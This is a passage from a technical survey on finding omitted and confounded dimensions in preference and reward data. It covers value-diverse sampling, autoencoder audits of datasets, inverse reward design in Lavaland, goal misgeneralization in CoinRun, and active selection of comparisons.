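| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |

The researchers summarise this as a jump from close to chance to around 70–90%, which fits traditional and survival values, with some exceptions. Replies from 21 models were enough to raise win rates for survival values to 60–65%, presumably because some of those models occasionally wrote a survival-minded reply. The data varied these dimensions only slightly, but even slight variation carries some information. The results for secular-rational values were weak, probably because the original models already leaned that way and were hard to beat.

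Missing information in the labels can't fully explain the failures of reinforcement learning. In those runs the judge scored fresh replies from the model in training, so it could have rewarded a traditional reply if one had appeared. The model may have written too few of them. The researchers also had to vary the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because under a weak penalty some runs collapsed into refusals. But negatively correlated replies still did better where the penalties were equal. The smaller Llama won 51% of comparisons when trained towards traditional values with independent replies from one model, and 83% when trained with negatively correlated ones.

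### How far to trust the judge

On 120 hand-labelled comparisons from the training experiment, the judge scored 85.8% on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3% on survival versus self-expression, with half credit for some errors involving ties. A slightly different version of the judge placed the 21 models in the earlier comparison. On the survey's replies, that version was 80–84% accurate for the traditional dimension and 88–91% accurate for the survival dimension, depending on the language.

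The judge's errors matter less than one would expect from these figures, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. The experiment tested whether a dataset could pass the judge's preferences on to a trained model, and independent sampling mostly failed to do so even for preferences the judge had defined. However, an 83% win rate shows only that the trained model became more traditional by the judge's standard, which people might not share.

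A more serious limit is that Zhang and colleagues scored success only on two dimensions they already had in mind. The sampling prompt didn't mention religion, tradition or security, so the gain can't have come from naming them. But a language model was presumably trained on a good deal of text about traditional and secular values, and might produce that contrast first when asked for diverse values. The researchers call this positive result weaker than the negative one, because ideally they would show gains on many other preferences. They give some examples of replies that vary in other ways.

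They then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four replies from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn, three of the replies were negatively correlated samples and the fourth was a default reply.

The way the researchers collected the data suggests some likely gaps. They had Llama generate prompts for annotators and told it to avoid emotional and physical health, politics and human rights, so it probably didn't generate prompts like "I'm struggling with a loss." But annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the suggested topics included religion and family, so the full dataset may still contain some comparisons between responses that offer condolences.

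### Listing what varies without a list to start from

Movva and colleagues tried to describe preference datasets without choosing the dimensions first. They distinguish measurable preferences (features that differ between the two replies in a pair) from expressed preferences (features that predict which reply people choose).

Their method starts with embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. For replies A and B, they subtract one embedding from the other:

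e_Δ = e_A − e_B

They then train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features to reconstruct each of these differences from the few features that are active, about four per pair on average. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Because there are so few features, each tends to capture a contrast that recurs in many pairs, such as a reply with emojis versus one without. The sign of a feature indicates which reply has more of it.

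GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the contrast. A smaller model then marks which reply in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. All the steps so far use only the replies.

The labels come in at the last step. For each remaining feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

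P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count, included because length often affects people's choices. The coefficient β then estimates how strongly the feature predicts those choices, though the association may not be causal.

This can expose preferences that nobody specified in advance. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request had the strongest effect, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request. Reversing 1,000 of the labels most affected by this preference raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, without a significant loss elsewhere. The discovery is useful, but refusal varied in 16% of the data, so it doesn't show that an audit can detect a feature that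 never varied.

### How complete the lists are

The features that Movva and colleagues report seem to capture real differences. The researchers measured how well the features predicted people's choices using AUC, a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766. The researchers estimate that the features captured about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

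In Community Alignment, annotators explained some of their choices. A language model classified 60.4% of these explanations as matching at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.

These tests check the listed features but don't measure how many differences the list omits, which is probably quite a few. On average, only 19.6 of the 32 features received a reliable description, though describing the principal components of the differences (the directions of greatest variation) yielded only 4.9. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 at the usual setting. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement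 over guessing.

A developer who finds no religious feature on such a list therefore can't conclude that religious framing never varied. It may have varied in too few pairs, or the describing model may have failed to describe it. The researchers think the embeddings probably lack information about whether an answer is correct, and they may lack information about religious framing too.

If religious framing never varied, the method would not flag it. Suppose v is the direction for religious framing in the embeddings, and v·e_Δ is zero for every pair. The autoencoder can rebuild that part of each difference perfectly by leaving it at zero, so a feature for v would not reduce its error. GPT-5 would also have no contrasting pairs to describe. The output lists only what varied, so someone has to find what is missing by comparing it with an outside list or another dataset. The labels can't help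 with this, because they contain no information about whether people care about an unvaried dimension.

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, has the same limitation because it deals only with expressed preferences. A language model reads individual labelled pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then clusters the principles, tests them against the data and ranks them. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 28 of its 50 top principles across five datasets significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from the autoencoder. It missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena and tended towards general principles such as answering directly with specifics. Both methods still contributed significant predictors when combined, so neither list covered everything the other found.

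*SEAL* (Revel et al., 2024) starts from a fixed list of features. A language model labels replies for these features, and the researchers predict a reward model's scores from the labels to estimate which features it has learned to reward. A developer could use the same labels to check whether a listed feature varied in the training data, but would miss any value that isn't on the list.

### Comparing one dataset with another

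PRISM and Community Alignment make a good comparison because annotators in both were asked to discuss something that reflected their values, but the replies were generated differently. PRISM's replies were sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's replies differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused to answer. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice, gave practical steps or advice about mindset, and sounded optimistic or critical.

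Style still varied in Community Alignment, though less. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points made a reply 48 points less likely to be chosen. Annotators also disagreed about this feature more than any other, and an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

One feature in Community Alignment, offering "cultural or spiritual reflections instead of concrete, practical details", resembles the bereavement example. On average, annotators disliked replies with this feature, but it was among the five on which they differed most. It also showed the strongest statistical evidence of a difference by political orientation. This supports the claim that negatively correlated sampling brings out real disagreements about values, and the method behind this finding didn't assume the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

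The same description also suggests that spirituality was confounded with practicality. If spiritual replies usually lacked practical details, a low weight on spirituality could reflect a wish for practical help. A religious person who wanted both might have chosen the secular reply. To learn how people feel about spirituality, a developer would need pairs in which both replies are equally practical. Asking a model to write replies with diverse values doesn't ensure this, because the model may change several things at once.

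A value can also vary mainly in responses to requests where it is irrelevant. Replies in Community Alignment that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. A search for unvaried dimensions would not flag sustainability, since the feature appeared in 13% of the data, but the dataset would still be a poor measure of how much people value the environment.

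Movva and colleagues also describe a procedure that a developer could adapt to look for gaps. They chose features that could apply to several datasets, then had a language model mark which reply had more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Because they wanted to compare people's preferences, they excluded any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs. A developer looking for gaps would examine these excluded features. For instance, a feature common in Reddit comments but nearly absent from a chatbot dataset would be a candidate for new comparisons.

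The Reddit data is useful here because people wrote the replies. Two chatbot datasets may share a gap because their models produce similar replies, and comparing the datasets would not reveal it. In the Reddit data, 18% of pairs differed in whether a reply offered anecdotes and encouragement or practical guidance, and 11% differed in whether it made a witty joke. Human writing also has limits, since people on Reddit seldom write the way others would want an assistant to reply to a bereavement.

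An audit can also compare a preference dataset with text in which people describe what they want. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons annotators gave for their judgements in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot replies, and in PRISM participants' survey answers about how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 records and 11.5% of the PRISM ones, words related to safety in 2.5% and 10.7%, and words related to tone in 3.6% and 25.5%. Words related to directness were more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2% against 8.3%.

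The difference in the fairness counts could mean that HelpSteer2's replies rarely differed in fairness, but it could also arise because people were asked different questions. A person explaining why one answer is better talks about that answer, while a person asked about AI in general may bring up problems that seldom occur in ordinary conversations. A developer can use the counts to make a short list of dimensions to test, but would have to examine the replies themselves to find out whether fairness varied.

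### Checking against inventories of values

Dimensions drawn from a survey may distinguish countries less well in conversations with a chatbot. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries in the original survey, which asks about topics such as God and abortion. On everyday chatbot prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that people's values along these dimensions varied little between countries but widely within each country.

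*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons not to rely on a questionnaire alone. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in standard value questionnaires and then explained their priorities in concrete situations. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. The communities also differed in which situations they thought revealed their values. A dataset might therefore vary respect for authority in questions about work but never in questions about family, and an average over the whole dataset would hide the gap.

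Yao and colleagues also argue that a choice between two replies is an ambiguous sign of someone's values, because the person may be responding to accuracy, helpfulness or fluency. A value that varied and mattered to people may therefore show only a weak effect because one reply was clearer or more helpful. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a possible example, in which truthfulness was the value people requested most but they sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

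*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset from one inventory and tests it with another. The researchers turned answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons representing people in 20 countries. They then trained models for five countries and scored them on GLOBE, a separate framework of nine cultural dimensions based on data from managers in 62 societies. A language model rated each trained model's answers to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and the researchers compared the average rating with the country's GLOBE score. The average error was up to 27.7% lower than for strong baselines.

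Scoring with a separate inventory avoids part of the weakness in the test of negatively correlated sampling, because the inventory's dimensions did not guide the construction of the data. Agarwal and colleagues included a model trained on Community Alignment among their baselines, so their design could in principle serve as an audit of that dataset. For an audit, the error on each dimension would be more useful than the average over all nine. But Community Alignment has no annotators from Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe, three of the five test countries, so even a large error on one dimension could come from missing people rather than from missing variation in the replies.

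Inventories also have gaps. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that concern what people ought to do. They dropped questions about personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services, because these don't specify what an AI should recommend. That makes sense for their purpose, but religious practice might well affect what a mourner wants to hear. GLOBE might cover some of what the survey omits, but two inventories can share an omission, especially when both concern life among people and neither covers how an AI system should behave.

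## Simulations with a deliberately omitted consideration

Researchers auditing a real dataset can't tell how many gaps they missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against. In a simulation, they can choose the true reward, leave part of it out of training, and test whether a method can handle the omission. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) did this with a robot and lava.

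In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it on maps like those she expects the robot to face. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it. A robot that maximises this reward literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

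### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward only as evidence about what she wants. She chose it because it led to good behaviour on her training maps, so it is informative about those maps but not necessarily about others.

The reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ might count the cells of each terrain along the route. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote (the proxy reward) and w* the weights that describe what she really wants. The method works out which routes the robot would take on the training map under w̃, and averages their feature counts to get φ̃(w̃). It then assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting routes are good by her true standard:

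P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃(w̃))

The number β represents Alice's skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best for the training map. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the true weights:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w*)

Here P(w*) is the prior, and Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·φ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written. Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another treats the routes that Alice's proxy produces as if she had demonstrated them, with β setting the number of demonstrations.

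In an invented example, the training map has two routes to the target, a dirt route with six dirt cells and a grass route with two dirt cells and two grass cells. Half the proxies available to Alice send the robot along each route, and she chooses one that sends it along the dirt route. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and β is 1. If each grass cell also has a reward of −1, the grass route is better (−4 against −6), and Alice would choose a dirt-route proxy 12% of the time. If each grass cell has a reward of −4, the dirt route is better (−6 against −10), and she would choose a dirt-route proxy 98% of the time. A robot that initially considered these two grass rewards equally likely now gives a reward of −4 per grass cell a probability of 89%.

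Suppose the prior also allows three values for the weight on a lava cell, −10, 0 and 10, with equal probability and independently of the other weights. The training map has no lava, so every proxy leads to a route that crosses none. The lava weight therefore contributes nothing to the numerator or to any term in Z, and each value keeps its probability of one third. A more skilful Alice or a hundred more maps without lava would leave these probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, the weight on religious framing has no effect on comparisons between secular replies.

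### Planning for the worst case

The robot is now given a map where it can cross two dirt cells and one lava cell, or go round on six dirt cells. Going round scores −6. Crossing scores −12, −2 or 8, depending on the lava weight, and averages −2. A robot that maximises its expected reward will cross, because averaging over the posterior is the same as planning with the mean weights, which ignores how uncertain they are.

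Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and pick the route that does best under the least favourable of them:

best route = argmax over routes of [min over sampled w of w·φ(route)]

The worst score for crossing is −12, so the robot goes round.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same contrast in a small grid where the learner infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations leave the reward of one tile unknown. Planning with the mean reward gave a value of 8.0 for crossing that tile and 5.2 for going around it. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

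Worst-case planning also depends on two choices that have little to do with lava. Searching for the worst weights separately at each step worked much better than searching once per route, probably because a sample then needs only one bad value for each terrain rather than a single set of weights that is bad for all of them. The planner also needs a reference point, because shifting the features can change its choice. If one action's features all become zero, its score is zero under every set of weights, and the planner chooses it unless the alternative is better under every set. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best, which makes an uncertain robot fall back on routes like those it took before.

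The robot's choice also depends on the prior. If the worst lava value in the prior were −3, crossing would score −5 at worst and the robot would cross. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how bad an unfamiliar thing might be.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested inverse reward design on simulated grids they call Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using inverse reward design entered lava on a test map with how often a robot that maximised the proxy reward literally did.

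In the easiest condition, each cell had an indicator for every terrain, including one for lava that was always zero in training. Inverse reward design largely kept the robot out of the lava. This shows that the planner can use the uncertainty, but it is a weak test of detection because lava was already among the candidate features.

In another condition, two sensors each reported whether a cell was dirt, grass or target, and they always agreed in training. On test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its proxy reward literally could mistake lava for its goal if the proxy relied on the wrong sensor. With inverse reward design, the posterior also included rewards that relied on the other sensor, since these would have produced the same behaviour in training. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

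In the hardest conditions, the robot had no lava indicator and instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depended on the terrain. To produce a proxy, the researchers took 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear regression to scores of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. The samples included no lava, so the regression's score for it was arbitrary. With inverse reward design, the robot still avoided lava about as well as it had with indicators, because the posterior included weights that fitted the training behaviour but penalised the numbers that lava produced.

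All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the proxy gave a reward to each label. The classifier had no label for lava, so it assigned lava cells to the three known terrains and was fairly likely to label at least one of them a target. Inverse reward design also had a harder inference problem, because it had to find linear weights on the 50 numbers that reproduced behaviour planned from the labels, and work out where those weights were uncertain. An auditor who sorts every chatbot reply into a fixed set of categories could similarly hide an unfamiliar kind of reply.

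### What the robot's caution can detect

The method detects novelty, whether or not the new thing matters. In the invented example, if the unfamiliar cell held gold worth 10, the posterior would be the same and the robot would still go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the posterior to ask the designer further questions.

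The robot's caution also starts only when it meets the lava, which may be after deployment. A developer could look for gaps earlier by listing the features whose uncertainty had not shrunk from the prior. With terrain indicators, the list would name lava and any other terrain that had an indicator but never appeared. If the features were the 50 numbers, the list would contain only unnamed directions, and the developer would still need to find out which terrain they corresponded to.

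The method can also give wrong results with high confidence if the reward function is too restricted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values, a linear reward probably couldn't represent what Alice wants. With idealised colours, a yellow target is (1, 1, 0), green grass is (0, 1, 0) and red lava is (1, 0, 0). Red is yellow minus green, so any linear reward that gives the target 1 and grass −0.2 must give lava 1.2. The robot could tell lava from grass, but worst-case planning wouldn't steer it away from lava, because every reward it considered would make lava better than the target.

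### Turning the uncertainty into questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) follows up the suggestion to question the designer. In its example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best choice on her training list is a $7 nonstop flight, and a reward based only on price and stops selects it. Because the assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during training, she forgets about them, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

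The original method learns only that the $7 flight was a good choice. In the active version, Alice chooses between reward functions, including ones that lead to second-best flights. For instance, with the weight on stops set to zero, she can choose between a reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the daytime flight, the method learns that she dislikes flying overnight. It selects each question based on how much information the answer is expected to give about the true reward.

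Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and moving around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly selected small questions led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. Choosing questions for how informative their answers would be improved results further, and the method often recovered the true reward completely. It could also learn a reward in which features interacted, even though the questions were about simple weighted sums.

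But every feature in these tasks varied in training. Alice's list included overnight flights, and she just had no reason to think about them. Mindermann and colleagues say their method still can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was. For a preference dataset, such questions could therefore help if spiritual and secular replies both exist but nobody has compared them, though they would not help if every reply is secular.

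He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe a method that proposes new environments to a reward designer. The designer writes a reward that works in a few traffic scenes, and the method searches a large set of other scenes for one that would reveal more about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward, and the process repeats. In a simulated task where a car merges into another lane, this improved the reward faster than showing simulated designers random scenes or scenes that looked difficult.

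The researchers also tried the method with 14 robotics experts. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, than rewards designed with random or difficult scenes. In some of the proposed scenes, experts rated the driving as bad although it broke none of the rules, for example when the car narrowly missed another. People could therefore recognise a fault that nobody had written a test for. A designer can also add a new feature, and the method then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

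This could reveal an unlisted consideration before deployment. However, the method picks scenes on which rewards built from the existing features disagree, so it would find a scene that exposes a missing feature only by luck. The study measured how well the cars drove, not whether the experts thought of new features. He and Dragan also note that unexpected failures remain possible if deployment differs drastically from the supplied scenes.

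### Omitted and confounded features in preference learning

Inverse reward design learns from a reward that a person wrote. Tien and colleagues studied similar failures when a model learns the reward from comparisons. They created runs by mixing a skilled robot's actions with random ones in different proportions, then used a known reward function to label the better run in each pair.

The feeding robot that carried a spoon behind a person's head was one of several examples. In another, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target with its tip. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it mostly spun its arm and succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. Faster joint movement had correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training runs, and optimisation pushed the speed far beyond anything in those runs.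 In an itch-scratching task, held-out accuracy was 92.8%, but the success rate was 1.3% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

As the dataset grew from 780 to 52,326 comparisons, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%. Scratching improved greatly when the researchers gave the reward model a feature recording whether the robot had completed a scratch. The model's inputs already contained the measurements needed to compute this feature, but it had not learned to combine them.

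The closest counterpart to the missing lava indicator is a feeding experiment in which the reward model could not observe the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the problem lay in the learned reward.

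Tien and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish situations in the comparison data from those the robot reached after optimisation, and used it to estimate the divergence between the two. The estimate was 45.7 when the food was hidden and 4.7 when it was visible. A developer can calculate this in simulation without knowing the true reward, so it might serve as a warning before deployment. Like the uncertainty about lava, though, it measures how unfamiliar the situations are and doesn't identify what is missing.

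The researchers had difficulty acting on the warning. When they penalised the robot for moving away from the training data, it exploited errors in the classifier and did even worse. In a preliminary test, they also sampled ten new runs from the robot in each of 50 rounds, labelled comparisons involving those runs and retrained the reward model, but the robot still performed poorly.

### Separating the coin from the wall

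A standard example of confounding uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. On new levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but training gave the agent no reason to distinguish reaching the coin from moving right.

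Langosco and colleagues greatly improved goal-directed behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze where an agent looked for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on how easily the system learns the wrong feature. These remedies also rely on someone suspecting that position matters.

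*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm meant to find the confound without being told about it. The agent trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins and no reward information. The algorithm compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then compare a high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the correct reward.

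After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a policy of moving right at random. An agent that pursued the average of both candidate rewards, without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%. This is stronger evidence of detection than Lavaland provides, since the method showed a person the two possibilities in a form they could judge. However, the researchers supplied levels in which the coin and the wall were in different places, and the algorithm had only two candidates to find. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper gives few details of how it works.

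In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid tasks to study confounds in comparisons. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward for still water fits them well. In the other three, the goal's usual position or a key's usual colour changes after training. Their method, IMPEC, ranks selected runs and uses the ranking to infer unlabelled comparisons.

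IMPEC's average return on a water task with lava was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The advantage was small on two of the other tasks, and the evidence is modest because each task was repeated only five times. In a separate test with 25 repetitions, standard learning failed six times and IMPEC twice. Standard learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 queries.

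IMPEC selects only from existing runs. It could help because the confounds were imperfect. An agent can also stand still away from the goal, and the goal or key looked different in about 10% of training environments.

### From robots to language models

The reasoning behind inverse reward design also applies to rewards that no person wrote. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats a reward inferred from people's choices as a proxy for what the designer wants. A developer could therefore regard a chatbot's reward model as reliable evidence only for replies like those in its training data.

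*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) planted a confound in a language task that asked models to find the odd one out among five foods. If four of the five are always fruits in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" works perfectly, but it fails when four are vegetables. A reward model trained only on such labels often did no better than chance (20%) on new categories. A reward model trained with the paper's method, DIAL, learned the intended rule after also training on unlabelled examples from the new category. DIAL succeeds by favouring rewards that carry over from one category to another, since the unlabelled examples don't reveal the right answer by themselves. Favouring such rewards would be a mistake if people's preferences differed between categories.

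*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trained a small Llama model to recommend hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were associated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. To correct for this, the researchers added ties, which were pairs of equally good profiles that differed only in those details. With 500 ties chosen by the paper's best selection method, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for another way of using ties. The researchers could construct the ties because they already knew which seven details were irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't test a way to discover confounds.

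The work on language models closest to inverse reward design is *The Alignment Auditor*, in which Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what a model had learned to value during training. They paired replies from a model trained to be less toxic with replies from the original model, and treated the less toxic model's replies as preferred. They then used these pairs to estimate a posterior over linear weights on the features that a language model computes for each text.

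The method's uncertainty behaved much like the robot's uncertainty about lava. It rose when the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, and across texts it correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with distance from the training data. Some correlation is expected, since uncertainty about the weights has more effect when feature values are large. The result suggests that the method detects unfamiliar text well, but the keywords were irrelevant by design, so a warning about them does not show whether people care about the unfamiliar feature.

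Bou and colleagues also trained a model using the posterior's mean as its reward. After one round of data, the model produced repetitive text that wandered off topic. After later rounds, its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. They interpret the shrinking posterior as a sign that fewer rewards remain compatible with the data.

Their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which makes that sign unreliable for finding gaps. In the earlier example, length and religious framing always varied together, so the labels determined only the sum of their weights. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of each weight should still be about 3.5 after training. The independent approximation would put it at about 0.2, and more labels would reduce it further, even though the labels cannot separate the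 two weights.

The same problem can hide an unvaried dimension. Each of the many features that together represent religious framing may vary for other reasons. The approximation would then show little uncertainty about any of their weights, even if no pair ever varied religious framing itself. To look for such a gap in the posterior, a developer would need to track how the weights vary together.

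## Experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

A developer can also use a posterior that tracks how the weights vary together to choose what to label next. In pool-based active learning, the learner picks from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples, such as pairs of replies that the developer has already sampled from a model. In the usual cycle, as Shen and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a reward model on the labels so far, scores every pair in the pool by how informative its label would be, sends the highest-scoring batch to annotators, and retrains the model with the new labels.

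The scores are meant to save money on labels, but they might also reveal gaps in the existing ones. If most of the top-ranked pairs contrast a spiritual reply with a secular one, the existing labels probably contain little information about that contrast.

### Rules for scoring a pair

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, picks the pairs whose predicted outcomes are closest to 50%. It is a poor way to look for gaps because a 50% prediction can result from either missing information or a real tie. A reward model with a weight of zero on religious framing predicts 50% when comparing a spiritual reply with an otherwise identical secular one, but it also predicts 50% for two identical replies. If the weight happens to be −5, the predicted chance that the spiritual reply is preferred falls below 1%, and the rule skips the pair.

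Mutual-information selection estimates how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about the weights. For a single pair, the expected gain is

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is the predicted chance that the first reply wins, the averages run over the posterior, and H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The gain is large when different plausible weights make confident but conflicting predictions. For two identical replies, all weights predict 50%, so the gain is zero.

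In the earlier example with 100 labels on each of three kinds of pair, the standard error on the accuracy weight was 0.18. One more label on a pair that differs by 1 in accuracy would provide about 0.005 bits of information. If the weight on religious framing still has its prior standard deviation of 5, a label comparing a spiritual reply with a secular one would provide about 0.65 bits, over a hundred times as much.

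D-optimal selection comes from the statistical theory of experimental design. It picks the pairs that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. When the posterior is roughly normal, a larger determinant means lower posterior entropy, so the rule tends to pick the same pairs as selection by mutual information.

### Why an unvaried dimension gets priority

Suppose a reward model has three features, and the labels so far provide information of 10 about each of the first two and none about the third. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 on each weight adds a ridge of 0.01 to each diagonal entry of the information matrix. The determinant is then 10.01 × 10.01 × 0.01, or about 1.

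A label on an evenly matched pair that differs by 1 on a single feature adds 0.25 to that feature's entry. For the first feature, this raises the entry from 10.01 to 10.26 and multiplies the determinant by about 1.025. For the third, it raises the entry from 0.01 to 0.26 and multiplies the determinant by 26. D-optimal selection therefore chooses the pair that differs on the third feature. The normal approximation exaggerates the benefit, because it converts the factor of 26 to 2.35 bits and a choice between two replies can provide at most one bit. It still ranks the pairs correctly.

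The priority declines as labels accumulate. A second even comparison on the third feature would roughly double the determinant, and after about 40 such comparisons, the information on that feature would match the information on the other two.

The determinant criterion also favors comparisons that separate confounded features. In the earlier example, where length and religious framing always differed by the same amount, an even comparison that varied only the framing would multiply the determinant by about 13.5 with the same ridge. Another pair that varied both features equally would multiply it by only 1.01.

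Choosing which pairs to label doesn't help if no pair in the pool differs on the third feature. That feature's entry stays at 0.01, and every score comes from the first two features. The developer can't tell from the ranking that the pool never varies the third feature, but could still find this out by inspecting the matrix.

The rule can miss a gap if the representation barely separates the replies. If a spiritual and a secular reply differ by only 0.03 on the relevant feature, comparing them multiplies the determinant by 1.023, slightly less than a comparison on a feature the labels already cover. An accidental weight can also hide a gap, because p(1 − p) comes from the current model's predictions. With a weight of −10 on the third feature, the predicted outcome is nearly certain, and the factor drops from 26 to 1.005. Averaging over the posterior reduces this problem, and leaving p(1 −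 p) out of the rule avoids it.

The factor is 26 whether the third feature records religious framing or the use of verse, so D-optimal selection could use many of its labels on differences that nobody cares about. But people can read and judge the pairs it selects. A developer who looked through the top-scoring pairs might notice that many contrast a prayer with practical advice, even if nobody had listed religion as a candidate. The new labels would then show whether people cared about that difference.

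### Tests on preferences between replies

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and sampled ten replies to each training prompt. In each round, the rules chose from about 20,000 pairs, and an existing reward model supplied the labels in place of a person. They then tested how well each newly trained model ranked 500 replies to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

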